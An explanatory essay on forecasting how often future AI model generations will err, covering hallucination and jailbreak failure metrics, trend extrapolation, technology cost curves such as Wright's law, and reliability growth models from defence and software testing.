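# Forecasting the reliability of AI models from error trends across generations

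## Measuring reliability and extending a trend

An AI model's reliability is how dependably it does what its developer and users intend. Whenever a new model comes out, developers and independent testers measure its reliability, mostly as failure rates, such as how often it answers factual questions incorrectly or complies with harmful requests it should have refused. Over the years, these measurements form short series with one value for each model generation. A generation is a numbered or named release that succeeds an earlier one from the same developer, as GPT-6 succeeded GPT-5.

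If error rates have fallen over the last three generations, a hospital choosing a system for its staff or a regulator drafting rules for next year would like to know how often the next generation will err. The obvious method is extrapolation, which extends a pattern fitted to past values. By the standards of reliability engineering, there is little else to go on before the new model has been tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence covers only the exact configuration tested. Evidence from an earlier model may therefore not apply to a new one.

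### What the rates count

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions. The model answers 60 correctly and 12 incorrectly, and says it does not know the other 28. Its accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60%. Its abstention rate is 28%, and its error share, the share of all questions answered incorrectly, is 12%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which here is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The denominator also includes partly correct answers, but this example has none. The hallucination rate estimates how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one. The benchmark also reports a net score, correct minus wrong answers per hundred questions, which here is 48.

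If the successor gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 10, its accuracy is higher than its predecessor's and its error share is lower, at 10%. But the hallucination rate rises from 30% to 50%, because the successor guessed at half of the 20 questions it could not answer correctly. Whether a forecast that "hallucinations will fall" is right therefore depends on which of the two rates it refers to.

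Sources define the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses "rate of hallucination" for the error share. It compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, their hallucination rates would be about 99% and 33%. Accuracy alone would show only a slight decline, but the error share fell by almost two thirds because the newer model declined to answer about half the questions. A model's willingness to guess can change a great deal in one release without a corresponding change in its knowledge.

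Security testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted jailbreaks or other attacks that work. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. The rate depends on the attacker as well as the model, since someone who tries last year's tricks on this year's model will probably record a lower rate than someone who invents new ones.

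Consistency is the degree to which a model gets the same result when it repeats a task. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or placing orders. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the result over all tasks. Ten successes in ten runs score 1, nine score 0.64 and five score 0. Ten failures also score 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. Used together, they can distinguish an agent that always completes the same half of its tasks from one that has a 50% chance of completing each task.

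### Three ways to extend a series

Take error rates of 20%, 14% and 11% for three successive generations. There are three common ways to go on from the last value.

| Rule | 4th generation | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drop (4.5 points each time) | 6.5% | 2% | −2.5% |
| Constant ratio (about 0.74 each time) | 8.2% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Halving the distance to a floor of 8% | 9.5% | 8.75% | 8.4% |

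The constant drop is the average fall so far, nine points over two steps. It ends in a negative rate, which is impossible. In *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, a review of forecasting research, Armstrong (2001) quotes Mark Twain's calculation of a similar trend. The Lower Mississippi had shortened by 242 miles in 176 years, and at that rate it would be a mile and three quarters long in another 742 years. For a quantity that is falling sharply towards zero, Armstrong prefers a constant ratio, which makes each drop smaller as the level falls and never goes below zero.

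A floor is a level below which the error rate does not fall under a given method or test. The approach to a floor is often the last part of an S-curve, in which change is slow, then fast, then slow again near a limit. Some floors come from the test, such as when the answer key is wrong. Others depend on the metric. OpenAI argues that accuracy can never reach 100% on real-world questions because some have no available answer, but that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. If so, accuracy has a ceiling below 100%, but the share of questions answered wrongly need not have a floor above zero.

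Error rates of 20%, 14% and 11% are not enough to establish which rule is right. The curve with a floor at 8% fits them exactly, since their distances from the floor are 12, 6 and 3 points. This is no evidence for the floor, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three falling values if the second drop is smaller than the first. Had the last value been 10.5%, the same calculation would have put the floor at 5.6%, and with 11.5% at 9.7%. These half-point changes are smaller than the sampling error, which is about two points either way for a measured rate of 11% on a test of 1,000 questions. The next release might not settle the matter, since a result of 8.8% on such a test would count against the constant drop but be compatible with both other rules.

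Armstrong calls extrapolation from fewer than five observations risky, and most series of model generations are about that short. The same review covers 32 studies that compared simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favours recent values) with more complex methods. Eighteen found no gain from complexity, and nine found the simpler method more accurate. Allowing the trend to speed up or slow down made forecasts more accurate in one of eight studies and less accurate in five. This is evidence against fitting a curve to a short series unless there is some outside reason to expect one.

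More data points do not always settle which curve a trend follows. The research group METR estimates a time horizon for each leading model, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR fitted an exponential to these estimates and reported that it explained 98% of the variation. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same 15 models and placed its point of fastest growth in June 2025, which had already passed. They said that the data alone could not rule out either curve. In October 2026, the critical reanalysis *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduced METR's plot, and the curve was still exponential.

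### Log-odds and nines

A constant ratio keeps a forecast failure rate above 0% but not below 100%, which matters because failure rates sometimes rise. A rate that went from 60% to 80% would next reach 107%. Forecasters avoid this by working with odds. A failure rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives about 10.7 to 1, a rate of 91%. The logarithm of the odds, called log-odds or the logit, has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on that scale always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. For the falling series, the line gives 8.0%, 5.8% and 4.1%, close to the constant-ratio forecast, because odds and rates are nearly equal when rates are low.

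*Forecasting within limits* (Hyndman, 2014) gives a general version. For a quantity *x* that must stay between *a* and *b*, one forecasts log((*x* − *a*)/(*b* − *x*)) and converts the result back to *x*. Setting *a* to 0 and *b* to 1 gives the ordinary log-odds, and raising *a* to 0.08 builds in the 8% floor. Converting the ends of a prediction interval (the range within which the next value should fall with a stated probability) in the same way keeps the interval inside the limits too.

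Engineers of very dependable systems tend to measure reliability in nines. One nine is 90% success, two nines are 99% and three are 99.9%, so each further nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate. It is 0 when everything fails and grows without limit as the failure rate approaches zero. An 11% error rate is 0.96 of a nine. If each generation's error rate is 0.74 times the previous one's, each generation adds 0.13 of a nine, so it would take about eight more generations to reach 1% and nearly eight after that to reach 0.1%. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation standard, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines for each hour flown. On a percentage chart, everything beyond the second nine would fit between 99% and 100%.

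### Scoring a forecast

A hindcast tests an extrapolation rule without waiting for the next release. It forecasts a known value using only earlier data, then compares the forecast with that value. From the first two error rates, 20% and 14%, a constant drop gives 8% for the third generation and a constant ratio gives 9.8%. The actual rate was 11%, so the forecasts were too low by 3 and 1.2 percentage points. The floor rule needs three values, so it cannot be tested this way unless there is a reason to fix the floor in advance.

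A miss of 3 points is hard to judge without a baseline. The usual one is the no-change forecast, which sets the next value equal to the last one. Here it gives 14% and also misses by 3 points, so on this single trial the constant-drop forecast did no better than assuming no progress.

The no-change baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, cites a comparison on 98 annual series of consumer product sales in which the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. Foresight (2025), a forecasting journal, reported that surprisingly few entrants beat it in a 2024 competition. It also does fairly well with language models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions and predicted each model's score on the next period's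 questions. Using only the last score gave an average error about a third smaller than using the mean of all earlier scores with yearly periods, and about a fifth smaller with monthly ones. In the monthly data, every method that modelled how scores changed over time was more accurate than the last score alone. The study forecast how unchanged models would score on newer questions, which is easier than forecasting how a new model will score.

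A forecast should also come with an interval. Over many forecasts, intervals stated at 95% should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but they often don't. Armstrong describes a study of monthly telephone sales in three Michigan cities in which 95% intervals, calculated from how well the model had fitted past data, contained only 81% of the outcomes. Intervals based on the errors of earlier forecasts contained 95%. Three generations of AI models yield only one or two hindcasts, which is far too few errors to base an interval on, so a forecaster has to use errors from other series.

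### Generations as a unit

Generations vary in size, though all of the above treats them as equal steps. By the release dates that Ge and colleagues list, 29 months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only three between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, might seem a better measure, but developers increasingly don't disclose it. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked at 27 closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, and found no compute figure for 19 of them, including all those released in 2026.

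One model name can also cover several products. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists one model separately at different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. It has separate entries for two versions of Gemini 4, with hallucination rates of 4% and 11%. A forecaster who needs a single value for Gemini 4 has to choose between these rates, and can easily pick the one that better fits the trend line.

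The tests change too. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), models often saturate a benchmark within several months, scoring so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Testers then replace the benchmark or make it harder. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its benchmark in October 2026, most models' net scores dropped although the models had not changed. Subtracting a fixed amount does not always correct for such a break. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's time-horizon test and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, with a wide margin of error.

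Training methods also change, which may be the hardest problem for anyone extending a trend line. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model explicitly trained to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from larger models and more data were flattening by then, and that reasoning started a second S-curve, which multiplied the first. They show mathematically that the product of several S-curves staggered in time can look like steady exponential growth until the last one levels off. If they are right, forecasting the next generation partly means predicting whether another new method will be ready in time.

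## Cost curves for 51 technologies: how large the forecast errors are

A forecaster with data on three model generations has one or two past forecast errors to learn from. Researchers who study technology costs have thousands, from products as different as transistors, beer and solar panels. Many of their series are also short, often 15 or 20 annual values. They found that a simple trend forecasts falling costs fairly well and that forecasters can estimate the likely size of its error in advance.

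### Wright's aircraft

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that each doubling of the number of aeroplanes built cut the cost per plane by about the same percentage. When he plotted the cost of each plane against its place in the production sequence, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line. This relationship became known as the experience curve or Wright's law.

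Wright's evidence was limited. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of his data sets covered fewer than 150 planes and the other fewer than 40, and the only initial reason for the straight line was that it made calculation easy. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve. Workers' growing skill was one of Wright's explanations, but others, such as spreading set-up time over more planes, have more to do with the scale of production than with learning.

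Mishina tested the curve on the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the Second World War. The first five planes of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. On a fitted experience curve, the hours fell 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. Boeing then cut production, and the planes delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, 39% more than in August. The curve would have forecast a further fall, because cumulative output was still growing.

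### Two laws with nearly the same forecast

The main alternative to Wright's law is to forecast cost from time alone. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters have generalised this into a "Moore's law" for any technology, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such rules on 62 technologies. The researchers fitted each rule to the data before a past date, then used it to forecast the costs after that date. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the choice of rule mattered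 little.

Two later studies wrote the laws as yearly steps. If *y* is the logarithm of cost and *x* the logarithm of cumulative production, then:

Moore's law: yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + nₜ

Wright's law: yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models log cost as a random walk with drift. Each year log cost changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, plus a random shock *n*. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), the change in log cost is proportional to the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. Shocks are permanent in both models, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. With an ordinary trend line, we would expect cost to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more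 accurate forecasts than the trend line on average, especially over short horizons.

Wright's law turns into Moore's law if production grows exponentially. Log cumulative production then rises by the same amount *r* every year, so ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) always equals ωr, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. Solar panel production has grown almost exponentially. In Lafond and colleagues' data, log cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year on average and log price fell by 0.121, which is an 11.4% fall in price. Dividing the change in log price by the change in log cumulative production gives an ω of −0.38, or a 23% fall in price per doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years at that growth rate, and a price that falls 11.4% a year also falls 23% in 2.2 years.

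Cumulative production usually grows smoothly because adding up output over many years evens out the annual swings. As a result, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law on the 51 products and technologies, even though its forecasts used actual future production figures. The two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

They would differ if someone deliberately changed the rate of production. If producing more panels makes them cheaper, a government can bring prices down sooner by paying for more panels. Under Moore's law, this would have no effect. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established the causal link. Cheaper products also sell more, so falling costs may be increasing production.

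### How far a trend should miss

The forecast from a random walk with drift is the last log cost plus the average past yearly change multiplied by the number of years ahead. The average of *m* yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by *m*, so the values in between don't affect it. In the earlier example, with error rates of 20%, 14% and 11%, the slope therefore depends heavily on which generation is chosen as the first and not at all on the middle one.

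Such a forecast can miss for two reasons. One is that new shocks arrive. Call their standard deviation *K*, the volatility, and the number of years ahead τ, the horizon. Independent shocks add up in their squares, so τ years of them contribute K²τ to the expected squared error. The other reason is that the forecaster has estimated the drift from only *m* changes. An average of *m* changes has a squared error of K²/m, and the forecast repeats this mistake every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its square τ² times as large, which contributes K²τ²/m. Past shocks cause the second error and future shocks the first, so the two are independent and their squares add up:

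expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

This formula assumes that the forecaster knows *K*. Usually the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, which makes the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

| Past changes (*m*) | Steps ahead (τ) | Squared error, *K* known | Squared error, *K* estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 K² | 3.75 K² |
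| 4 | 4 | 8 K² | 24 K² |
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 K² | 1.17 K² |
| 20 | 4 | 4.8 K² | 5.4 K² |

If *K* is known, a short history adds little error one step ahead, where most of the error comes from the new shock. Four steps ahead, the expected squared error is two thirds larger with four past changes than with 20. A short history increases the error much more if *K* has to be estimated. With three past changes, the expected squared error is infinite.

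The formula also shows when the trend beats the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast misses the new shocks and the whole drift, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². The trend does better only if the drift is larger than K/√m, whatever the horizon. With four past changes, the drift has to exceed half the volatility. The trend's advantage is small even for solar panels, which are famous for steady progress. They had a drift of about 0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15 in Farmer and Lafond's data, so a trend based on four changes would have an expected squared error 13% below that of the no-change forecast one year ahead, and 28% below it four years ahead.

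### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used a window of six annual costs, which gives five yearly changes, to forecast the cost in every later year of the series, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward by a year and repeated this until the data ran out. They chose a short window because it allowed far more forecasts from each series, and they made 6,391 forecasts across all the technologies.

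Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors before pooling them, because a 10% error is large for milk, which has a volatility of 0.02, but small for computer memory, which has a volatility of 0.38. They divided each error by the volatility estimated from its own window, and then by the square root of τ + τ²/m to make errors at different horizons comparable. If the model was right, all the rescaled errors should follow a single known distribution.

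The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a shock in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. They added a parameter for it and chose a value of 0.63 to match the errors. The predicted spread then agreed with the actual errors at nearly all horizons. Because they chose the value to fit, the agreement in overall size is not independent evidence, but fitting one parameter couldn't have guaranteed a match at 20 different horizons or in the shape of the distribution. Estimating the parameter from the individual series gave an average of only about 0.25, which left the predicted spread too narrow.

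Lafond and colleagues repeated the test with Wright's law on 51 of the technologies, leaving out two that lacked usable production figures. They used a lower autocorrelation value of 0.19, the average across the series, and found the errors compatible with the model. Other methods of choosing this value gave about 0.4.

When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window in their hindcasts from four changes to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would have if the drift had been constant, which is some evidence that the trends were stable. Old data were still useful, although some series contained clear breaks. At horizons beyond 11 years, the forecasts showed signs of bias, as costs fell somewhat less than predicted.

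Costs that fell faster were harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift, which is the average yearly fall in log cost. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year on average, but its volatility was as large as its drift. A steep past decline therefore justifies a lower central forecast, but usually also a wider interval around it.

### Solar panels after the forecast

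Farmer and Lafond published a forecast for solar panels, starting from a price of $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Their parameters give a median of about $0.25 for 2025, in 2013 dollars, and a 95% interval from about $0.05 to $1.27. By the end of 2025 the price was about $0.09, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026*, an article on an annual industry report. That is inside the interval but well below the median, and it would be even lower in 2013 dollars. Even with data on 33 past changes, the interval extended above the 2013 price, so it included the possibility of no progress in twelve years.

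However, the price in 2025 reflected a glut as well as the cost of production. Manufacturers had built far too many factories, and *Trends 2025* (2025), from the International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS), describes prices so low that they threatened manufacturers' survival. Prices fell by half in 2023 alone, according to pv magazine's *ITRPV says solar module prices fell 50% in 2023* (2024). Part of the gap between the median and the outcome may therefore be due to the glut, which could reverse, rather than to cheaper production.

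Nagy and colleagues instead forecast the cost of electricity from household solar systems. Using data up to 2009, they expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They estimated that electricity from large plants would cost about two thirds as much, or 2.3 cents. Solar power actually cost 4.4 cents in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, which reports data from the International Renewable Energy Agency. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in size and the dollars differ in value. Still, the electricity forecast seems to have been too low and the panel forecast too high, although both extrapolated the progress of the same technology. The cost of electricity also includes installation and other equipment, which have not become cheaper as quickly as the panels.

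More elaborate methods did much worse. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs from the energy models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and all were below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. The models' builders didn't intend the projections as forecasts. A published forecast from 2010 that simply applied Wright's law came far closer. When Way and colleagues used Wright's law to hindcast solar, wind and battery costs, most of the later costs were within the 95% intervals.

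### From costs to AI error rates

Applying Wright's law to an AI model's error rate requires a measure of experience. Training compute is an obvious candidate because developers choose how much to use, as a manufacturer chooses its output. But Costa found that most closed models have no published compute figure. The number of users might stand for the failures that developers see and correct, but a more reliable model probably attracts more users, so the cause could run the other way. The number of training tasks is closest to practice in the everyday sense, but that count would have to come from the developer.

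A good fit would not show which of these is right. If the error rate falls exponentially, it will form a straight line on log-log axes against any quantity that grows exponentially, for the same reason that the two cost laws coincide. Moore's law is simpler and nearly as accurate for forecasting the next generation. Wright's law becomes useful if a developer is about to change its spending sharply, but only if the chosen quantity causes the improvement.

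Another difference is that Boeing had frozen the B-17's basic design before it built the planes in Mishina's curve, and it treated the later versions as one model. A new AI generation may have a new design and a new training method, so it is more like a new model of bomber than another B-17. The cost data as a whole are a better match, since the makers of transistors and solar panels changed their designs many times. The trends mostly continued through those changes.

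The small number of generations is a more serious problem. Three generations give only two changes, too few for a usable estimate of volatility, so the forecaster has to take one from other data. In the earlier example, with error rates of 20%, 14% and 11%, the logarithm of the error rate falls by an average of 0.30 per generation, which puts the next rate at 8.2%. In the cost data, a technology that improved this fast would have a volatility of about 0.25. With that volatility and two past changes, the formula gives a 95% interval from 4.5% to 15% for the next generation and from 2.3% to 16% for the one after. Doubling the squared error, as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts would suggest, widens the first interval to between 3.5% and 19%. Both intervals for the next generation include 11%, which would mean no change.

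These intervals use a volatility estimated from yearly costs, and nobody has shown that error rates per generation are equally volatile. Error rates may well be more volatile, because few manufacturers can change their costs as abruptly as a developer can change how often a model guesses. The formula needs a volatility estimated from AI error rates, which requires pooling many series, as the cost researchers did.

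The choice of technologies makes the cost record look better than it would have to a forecaster at the time. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They chose these using the complete series, including the years that the hindcasts then forecast. Someone with only the first six years of data could not have known which technologies would pass this test. The original 66 were not a random sample either, because most came from published studies of experience curves. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, list data selection bias among the common faults of technology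 forecasts.

For AI, the corresponding mistake would be to pick the reliability metrics that have improved so far and treat their past progress as typical. The hindcasts show how well a trend predicts once a technology is known to belong to the improving group, but they are much less useful for deciding whether something like resistance to jailbreaks belongs to that group.

Finally, an error rate, unlike a cost, cannot exceed 100%. Using log-odds keeps the forecast below that limit, but a volatility measured on log costs does not apply at high error rates, because a given change in log-odds then corresponds to a much smaller change in the logarithm of the rate.

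The lower end is harder to deal with. Some of the energy models assumed that the cost of solar power could never fall below certain levels, called floor costs, but actual costs repeatedly did. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and do not use them. An error rate can have a real floor, though, when a test's answer key contains mistakes. An S-curve would allow for one, but *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) found, in work on energy technologies, that standard methods of estimating S-curves are biased. Checking the answer key is a safer way to find such a floor than fitting a curve to three or four generations of models.

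## Failure rates of machines and software during testing

Engineers have also fitted experience curves to failures, which are more like AI error rates than costs are. When a manufacturer tests a new machine, its engineers look for the cause of each failure, change the design and resume testing. The machine should fail less often as testing continues. If it improves at a steady rate, they can forecast how much more testing it needs.

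### Duane's curve

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found that several very different mechanical and electromechanical systems had become more reliable at similar rates during development. Duane, who worked at General Electric, divided the number of failures so far by the number of test hours so far. This cumulative failure rate fell as a power of the test hours, just as cost falls as a power of cumulative production under Wright's law. If N(T) is the number of failures in the first T hours, then:

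N(T)/T = K T⁻ᵅ

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −α. The cumulative rate lags behind the machine's actual condition, though, because it includes failures from before the latest fixes. In 1974 Larry Crow turned Duane's pattern into a statistical model that gives the current rate. It became known as Crow-AMSAA, after the US Army agency that promoted it. Failures occur at random, at a rate that depends on the test hours so far:

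λ(T) = μβTᵝ⁻¹

Here β equals 1 − α and μ equals Duane's K. The machine is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if β is above 1. The current failure rate is always β times the cumulative failure rate.

ReliaWiki's *Duane Linear Regression Examples*, a page of textbook exercises, lists the cumulative failures of one system under test: 2 by 200 hours, 3 by 400, 4 by 600 and 11 by 3,000. Between the first and last readings, test hours grew 15-fold and failures 5.5-fold, so β is log 5.5 divided by log 15, or 0.63. The cumulative rate after 3,000 hours is one failure per 273 hours, which makes the current rate one per 433 hours. With continued testing and fixing, the model's projected rate at 10,000 hours would be one failure per 680 hours. A tenfold improvement on the current rate, which is one more nine, would take 500 times as much testing, or 1.5 million hours, which is 171 years on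 a single machine.

Eleven failures are too few for such a long projection. The standard error of β is roughly β divided by the square root of the number of failures, which here is 0.19. If β were one standard error lower, the tenfold improvement would take about 60 times as much testing, and if it were one standard error higher, more than 300,000 times as much. The curve is much more accurate over a short range. A curve fitted to only the first three readings would have predicted 11.0 failures by 3,000 hours, and the actual number was 11, but this is a textbook example and the numbers may have been chosen because they fit.

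### The record in defence

The US Department of Defense uses growth models to plan tests, track progress and project reliability. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study by an expert panel, describes a poor record. Of 52 major systems that the department's test office reported on between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full production. The study also cites figures for operational tests, in which typical military users operate a system under realistic conditions. For the most expensive systems, 41% of these tests met the reliability requirement between 1985 and 1990, but only 20% did between 1996 and 2000. The failure rate was lower in a broader count, in which 30% of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate the required reliability.

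Missing a requirement does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong, since the requirement depends on what the military needs. Some of these systems also had more failures in the first test than the plan allowed for the whole programme, so no growth curve could have brought them back within the plan.

But the projections also tended to be too high. They often count fixes that nobody has tested yet. Experts estimate how much of each known failure mode (a particular way of failing) a fix will remove, and analysts lower the failure rate accordingly. The National Research Council points out that the projection will be biased upwards if analysts leave out failure modes that have not appeared yet.

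Tests during development were also easier than real use. The National Research Council presents data on 44 Army systems and says development tests are often too optimistic. The operators were highly trained and often knew the sequence of events in advance. The tests also left out enemy countermeasures and simulated some system functions. In one case, a vehicle stood still and ran on external power during the development test, and its turret accounted for 8% of the failure rate. When soldiers drove the vehicle in the operational test, the turret accounted for 60%. Analysts had reweighted the development data to match the expected use, but this raised the turret's share only to 24%, because reweighting can't add failures that didn't occur in the test.

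The panel accepted growth models for planning tests and tracking progress. For planning, it suggested taking β from similar systems already tested, much as a forecaster with three AI generations has to take the volatility from other series. It did not support using the models to forecast reliability without first validating them, and it expected validation to show regularly that they could not predict "past the very near future". This expectation did not come from hindcasts like those for technology costs.

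### A finite stock of faults

Software doesn't wear out, and a conventional program that fails on a particular input will usually fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. This suggests a different curve. If a program starts with a fixed number of faults and each correction removes one, testers should eventually run out of faults to find. In the Goel-Okumoto model, which dates from 1979, the expected number of faults found by time *t* is:

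m(t) = a(1 − e⁻ᵇᵗ)

The number of faults at the start of testing is *a*, and *b* is the rate at which testing uncovers each remaining fault. The failure rate is *b* times the number of faults left. With 100 faults and a *b* of 1% per hour, testers find 63 faults in the first 100 hours, 23 in the next 100 and 9 in the 100 after that. The failure rate falls tenfold every 230 hours, so each additional nine of reliability takes another 230 hours of testing. On Duane's curve in the example above, each nine took 500 times as much total testing as the one before.

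The model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which is why each extra nine of reliability takes so little testing. Data that E. N. Adams of IBM published in 1984 contradict this assumption. Adams sorted the faults in nine IBM products by how often each would cause a failure, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces the results. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, while about 1% or fewer would each cause one every 19 months or so.

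In the first of the nine products, the most frequent 2% of faults would cause about two thirds of all failures, and the rarest 63% would cause only 2%. If IBM had perfectly corrected every fault the first time it appeared, then by these figures the failure rate would have fallen tenfold after about 95 years of combined customer use and a hundredfold after about 2,000 years. A thousand customers accumulate 2,000 years of use in two years, whereas a test laboratory with ten machines would need 200 years.

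Littlewood also describes a command and control system in which the mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds while the total test time grew almost twelvefold. All the data sets that Littlewood's research centre had analysed showed similar diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

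Experts disagree on how well software reliability growth curves predict failures. Littlewood considers them accurate in many cases at modest levels of reliability, as long as the tests resemble real use and the forecaster checks how well several models have predicted the same program's earlier failures. The National Research Council considers them of "at best, limited use" for prediction, mainly because corrections sometimes introduce new faults, so reliability doesn't rise steadily. Littlewood is probably right about short-range forecasts, where a forecaster can check the predictions as new failures occur, but that doesn't help with long-range forecasts.

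### Three divided by the number of trials

Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than any of these programs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs to examine whether a growth curve could establish a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of its failure rates reached the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

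Even the estimate of 17 more corrections was optimistic. The last three corrections had each cut the failure rate by between 19% and 44%, but the fitted line put the next value at one-twelfth of the last one, because two large early reductions had made the line steep. At the average pace of the last three corrections, the program would have needed about 65 more.

Whatever curve is fitted, a fault that shows up once in a billion inputs takes about a billion inputs to find. A simple rule gives the number of trials needed to show a given level of reliability. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all *n* trials pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small *p*, the bound is about 3/n.

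| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 1,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without failing. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

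Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit in terms of time. By Littlewood's later account, they showed that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when *t* equals t₀. The program would then need to have run for 99 years without failing to have a 99% chance of getting through the next year.

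The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can check a forecast. If the trend predicts a 99.999% success rate for the next AI generation and the new model answers all 1,000 test questions correctly, the result shows only that its success rate is probably above 99.7%. A model that failed a hundred times as often as forecast would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score.

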